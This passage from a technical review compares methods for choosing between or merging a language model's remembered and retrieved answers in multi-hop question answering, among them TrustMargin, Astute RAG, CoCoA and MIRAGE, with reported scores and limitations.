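TrustMargin scored higher than both memory alone and retrieval alone in all six cases. Across the two sets, the 8B model averaged 37.25 from memory, 36.28 with retrieval and 42.61 when TrustMargin chose between the two answers. A perfect selector would have averaged about 50.2, so TrustMargin closed 41% of the gap between memory and perfect selection. For the 3B and 1B models, it closed 37% and 25% of the gap between the better source and perfect selection.

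These percentages use as a baseline the source that was better on average over both sets. But retrieval was always better on 2WikiMultihopQA, and memory on ComplexWebQuestions. A developer who knew this could use a different source for each set and average 38.9 with the 8B model. Measured from 38.9, TrustMargin recovered about a third of the gap.

With the 8B model, TrustMargin chose the closed-book answer 60% of the time when that answer was better, and the retrieval-based answer 76% of the time when that one was better. The rates were 66% and 78% for the 3B model, and 61% and 67% for the 1B model. Choosing at random would give 50% in each case.

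Such rates help more when memory and retrieval each get a similar number of questions right that the other gets wrong. In the invented table at the start of this report, 10 of the 100 questions were right only from memory and 20 only with retrieval. Choosing at the 8B model's rates would give about 51 right answers, compared with 50 from always using retrieval. If the split were 15 and 15, the same rates would give about 50 right answers, compared with 45 from either source alone.

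The real scores fit this pattern. TrustMargin gained 3.1 to 5.2 points over the better source in the three cases where the sources were within 3.5 points of each other. In the other three, it gained 0.9 to 2.2 points.

Removing M_prior lowered the 8B model's average by 3.6 points, and removing M_bind lowered it by 2.2. M_prior alone therefore produced more than half of the total gain, and it needs no passages for scoring. The loss from removing M_prior may be overstated, because a threshold of −1.5 suits a score that is usually negative, and Xu and colleagues don't describe choosing a new one for M_bind alone.

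They also paired closed-book answers with answers from more elaborate retrieval methods. With the 8B model, TrustMargin raised IRCoT's average from 35.6 to 41.7. It barely changed FLARE's average, which the researchers attribute to FLARE's answers being too similar to the closed-book ones.

### Where TrustMargin may not work

The experiments limited answers to 20 tokens, and the prompts asked for a short phrase or a single word. Letting the model write out its reasoning first might have improved both answers and changed how often they disagreed. The setup may also have weakened the competing methods. IRCoT scored slightly below a single search on 2WikiMultihopQA here, but Moskvoretskii and colleagues found it eight points ahead with the same 8B model.

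The retrieval-based answers may also have been worse because the 20 passages did not all fit in the context. The maximum context was 2,048 tokens, or about 100 per passage. Researchers often divide Wikipedia into passages of 100 words, or roughly 130 tokens, and 20 of those would not fit. If the program cut off useful passages, the test made retrieval look worse and memory look more valuable than they would with a longer context.

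M_prior can count against a correct answer that the model never learned. If someone took office after the model's training ended, the model may give that person's name a very low probability based on the question alone. With an M_prior of −4, M_bind would have to exceed 5 for the system to choose the right name. Both test sets are older than the models, so they provide little evidence about this problem.

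Averaging over tokens can also make the threshold stricter for short answers than for long ones. Often only the first token of a long name is hard to predict. If that token has a log probability of −4 and the next three are almost certain, the name scores about −1, while a one-token answer with a log probability of −4 scores −4.

Xu and colleagues used the same weight of 0.5 and threshold of −1.5 for every model and test set, which limits how closely the rule could fit any one of them. However, they don't mention using separate questions to choose these values, and they show the effect of other values on the same two test sets. The reported gains may therefore be slightly too high. Many nearby settings also scored well, so the results don't depend on one particular threshold.

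Like Intent-Guided Decoding, TrustMargin needs token probabilities, so it won't work with many commercial services. It is also slower, taking 4.6 seconds per question with the 8B model, compared with 1.0 for an ordinary retrieval-based answer. Scoring took most of that time because four of the six scores require the model to read the passages again.

Stronger models may change the choice between the two answers. In *Hi-Q* (2026), GPT-5 scored 37.6 F1 on MuSiQue from memory, compared with 21.7 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-5 also often wrote search queries containing bridge entities that no passage had mentioned. Since such a model already draws on memory when it answers from retrieved text, its two answers may share more errors, and a selector can't help when both are wrong.

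### Training a selector to read both answers

A separate model can learn from examples which answer to choose. In *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026) trained a small language model to read the question, five passages and both answers, then predict how much better the retrieval-based answer was. They trained it separately for each test set, on 24,000 questions per set. They scored the answers with three automatic measures of how well an answer matches the official answer in meaning.

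With Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, the selector recovered 50% to 59% of the gap between always using retrieval and choosing perfectly. With Falcon 3 10B, it recovered 18% to 50%. Reading the answers made a large difference, since signals available before retrieval barely correlated with how much retrieval helped.

The results were much weaker when GPT-4o judged Falcon's HotpotQA answers. Always using retrieval scored 0.525, and a perfect selector would have scored 0.587. The trained selector scored 0.513, 0.522 or 0.533, depending on which automatic measure it was trained on, so two of the three versions did worse than always using retrieval. They may have learned to predict the automatic measures better than they predicted correctness. HotpotQA is also a hard case for a selector because memory scored only 0.317, far below retrieval.

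A selector can also work without token probabilities. *Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering* (2026) tested one that compared each pair of answers in both orders and declared a tie if the order changed its choice. On 120 questions, it recovered 57% to 64% of the gap, depending on which answer the researchers used for ties. Both answers came from retrieval systems with similar scores, so this was an easier setting than most choices between memory and retrieval.

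### Merging remembered and retrieved statements

A system can also combine facts from the model's memory with facts from the passages instead of choosing one answer. This could help when both answers are wrong. For example, if the question asks for the mother of the singer of "Superstition", the model might name the wrong singer even though it can recall Stevie Wonder's mother, while the passages identify Wonder as the singer but leave out his mother.

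Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, do this with prompts alone:

1. The model writes a passage from memory, or none if it has no reliable information.
2. It reads this passage alongside the retrieved ones, with each labeled by source. It groups statements that agree, separates those that conflict and drops irrelevant ones.
3. It proposes an answer for each group, compares how reliable the groups are and returns the best-supported answer.

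One question was who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The model's own passage named Zachary Levi, and one retrieved document seemed to support that answer. Four other documents named Jason Lee, so the model correctly chose Lee.

The researchers tested Astute RAG on about 1,000 questions with ten Google results each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54.5% from memory and 55.5% with ordinary retrieval. On 19.2% of the questions, only one of these answers was right: the one from memory in 47.4% of those cases and the one from retrieval in 52.6%. Choosing well between the two answers helps most when the split is this even. Always choosing the right answer when there was one would have scored about 64.6%. Astute RAG scored 61.7%, about two-thirds of the possible gain over ordinary retrieval.

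Most of this gain came from choosing well between conflicting answers. Astute RAG gave the right answer in about 80% of the conflicts. If it kept every answer that both sources got right, these two groups would account for 60.8 points of its score, and only about one point would have come from questions that both sources got wrong.

The four test sets consist mainly of single-hop questions, which offer few chances to take different hops from different sources. The method also depends on the model's ability to follow complex instructions. With the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo, it scored 51.3%, almost the same as a simpler method that switches between memory and retrieval (51.2%).

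*CoCoA* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested merging on multi-hop questions. Llama 3.1 8B wrote an answer and a supporting passage from memory, did the same from retrieved text, then reasoned in writing about all four texts. On HotpotQA, merging scored 41.2 F1, compared with 27.1 from memory and 34.2 with ordinary retrieval. But retrieval with written reasoning scored 38.7, so merging added at most 2.5 points to that. On 2WikiMultihopQA, merging scored 31.9, compared with 28.4 from memory and about 25 with retrieval, with or without written reasoning, so some of the gain there probably came from using both sources.

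### Comparing the sources hop by hop

Choosing a source for each hop has a higher maximum accuracy than choosing between whole answers. Suppose memory gets each of two hops right 60% of the time and retrieval 70%, with independent errors. A perfect selector would be right 67% of the time if it chose between finished answers and 77% if it chose at each hop. But choosing at each hop requires more choices. If the selectors chose correctly in only 70% of conflicts, accuracy would be 52% for whole answers and 55% for separate hops.

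*MIRAGE* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes this choice at each hop. The system breaks the question into single-hop questions and answers each one using retrieved text. The same model then checks whether the answer fits the question. If it doesn't, the model estimates the probability that the answer is true. If that probability is at least 50%, the system uses the remembered answer. Otherwise, it answers again from the retrieved text.

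On MQuAKE-CF-3K, a set of multi-hop questions with deliberately changed facts, MIRAGE raised GPT-3.5's accuracy to 68.4%, from 61.3% with an earlier method. Most of the gain came from a separate component that repairs broken reasoning chains, such as those that repeat a step. Accuracy was 67.9% with that component alone and 64.0% with the source choice alone.

The rule for choosing a source is also hard to justify. When a remembered fact conflicts with an updated one, the correct answer in the test is the updated one, but MIRAGE uses memory whenever the model is confident. The confidence measure did separate conflicting facts from new ones, but the new facts concerned invented countries such as "Fyldros", and recognizing that a country is unfamiliar is easier than recognizing that a memory is wrong.

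*Micro-Act* (Huo, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the model write out what it remembers, compare it with the retrieved text and split any comparison that is too complex into smaller claims. On multiple-choice questions from MuSiQue and SQuAD, with passages that supported a wrong option, this raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from 43.8% to 59.5%, though an earlier method that also wrote out remembered facts reached 55.3%. Huo and colleagues found that models sometimes invented explanations that made two contradictory claims seem compatible, and that GPT-4o did this more often than the smaller GPT-4o mini.

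A system can also use the remembered chain to guide its search. In *Can Hallucinations Be Useful?* (2026), a small model answers from memory, then writes the facts behind its answer as triples, such as "Superstition – singer – Stevie Wonder". The method uses these triples to search for text that supports or contradicts them, then corrects the answer.

When two reasoning chains disagree on an early hop, the order in which their steps are compared matters. *Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) describes a system that lines up the reasoning chains of several copies of a model and has the copies debate only the earliest step on which they disagree. The paper doesn't compare memory with retrieval, but the same approach could be used to do so. If the remembered chain named Wonder as the singer and the retrieved one named Jeff Beck, the system would settle who sang the song before comparing the mothers'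 names.
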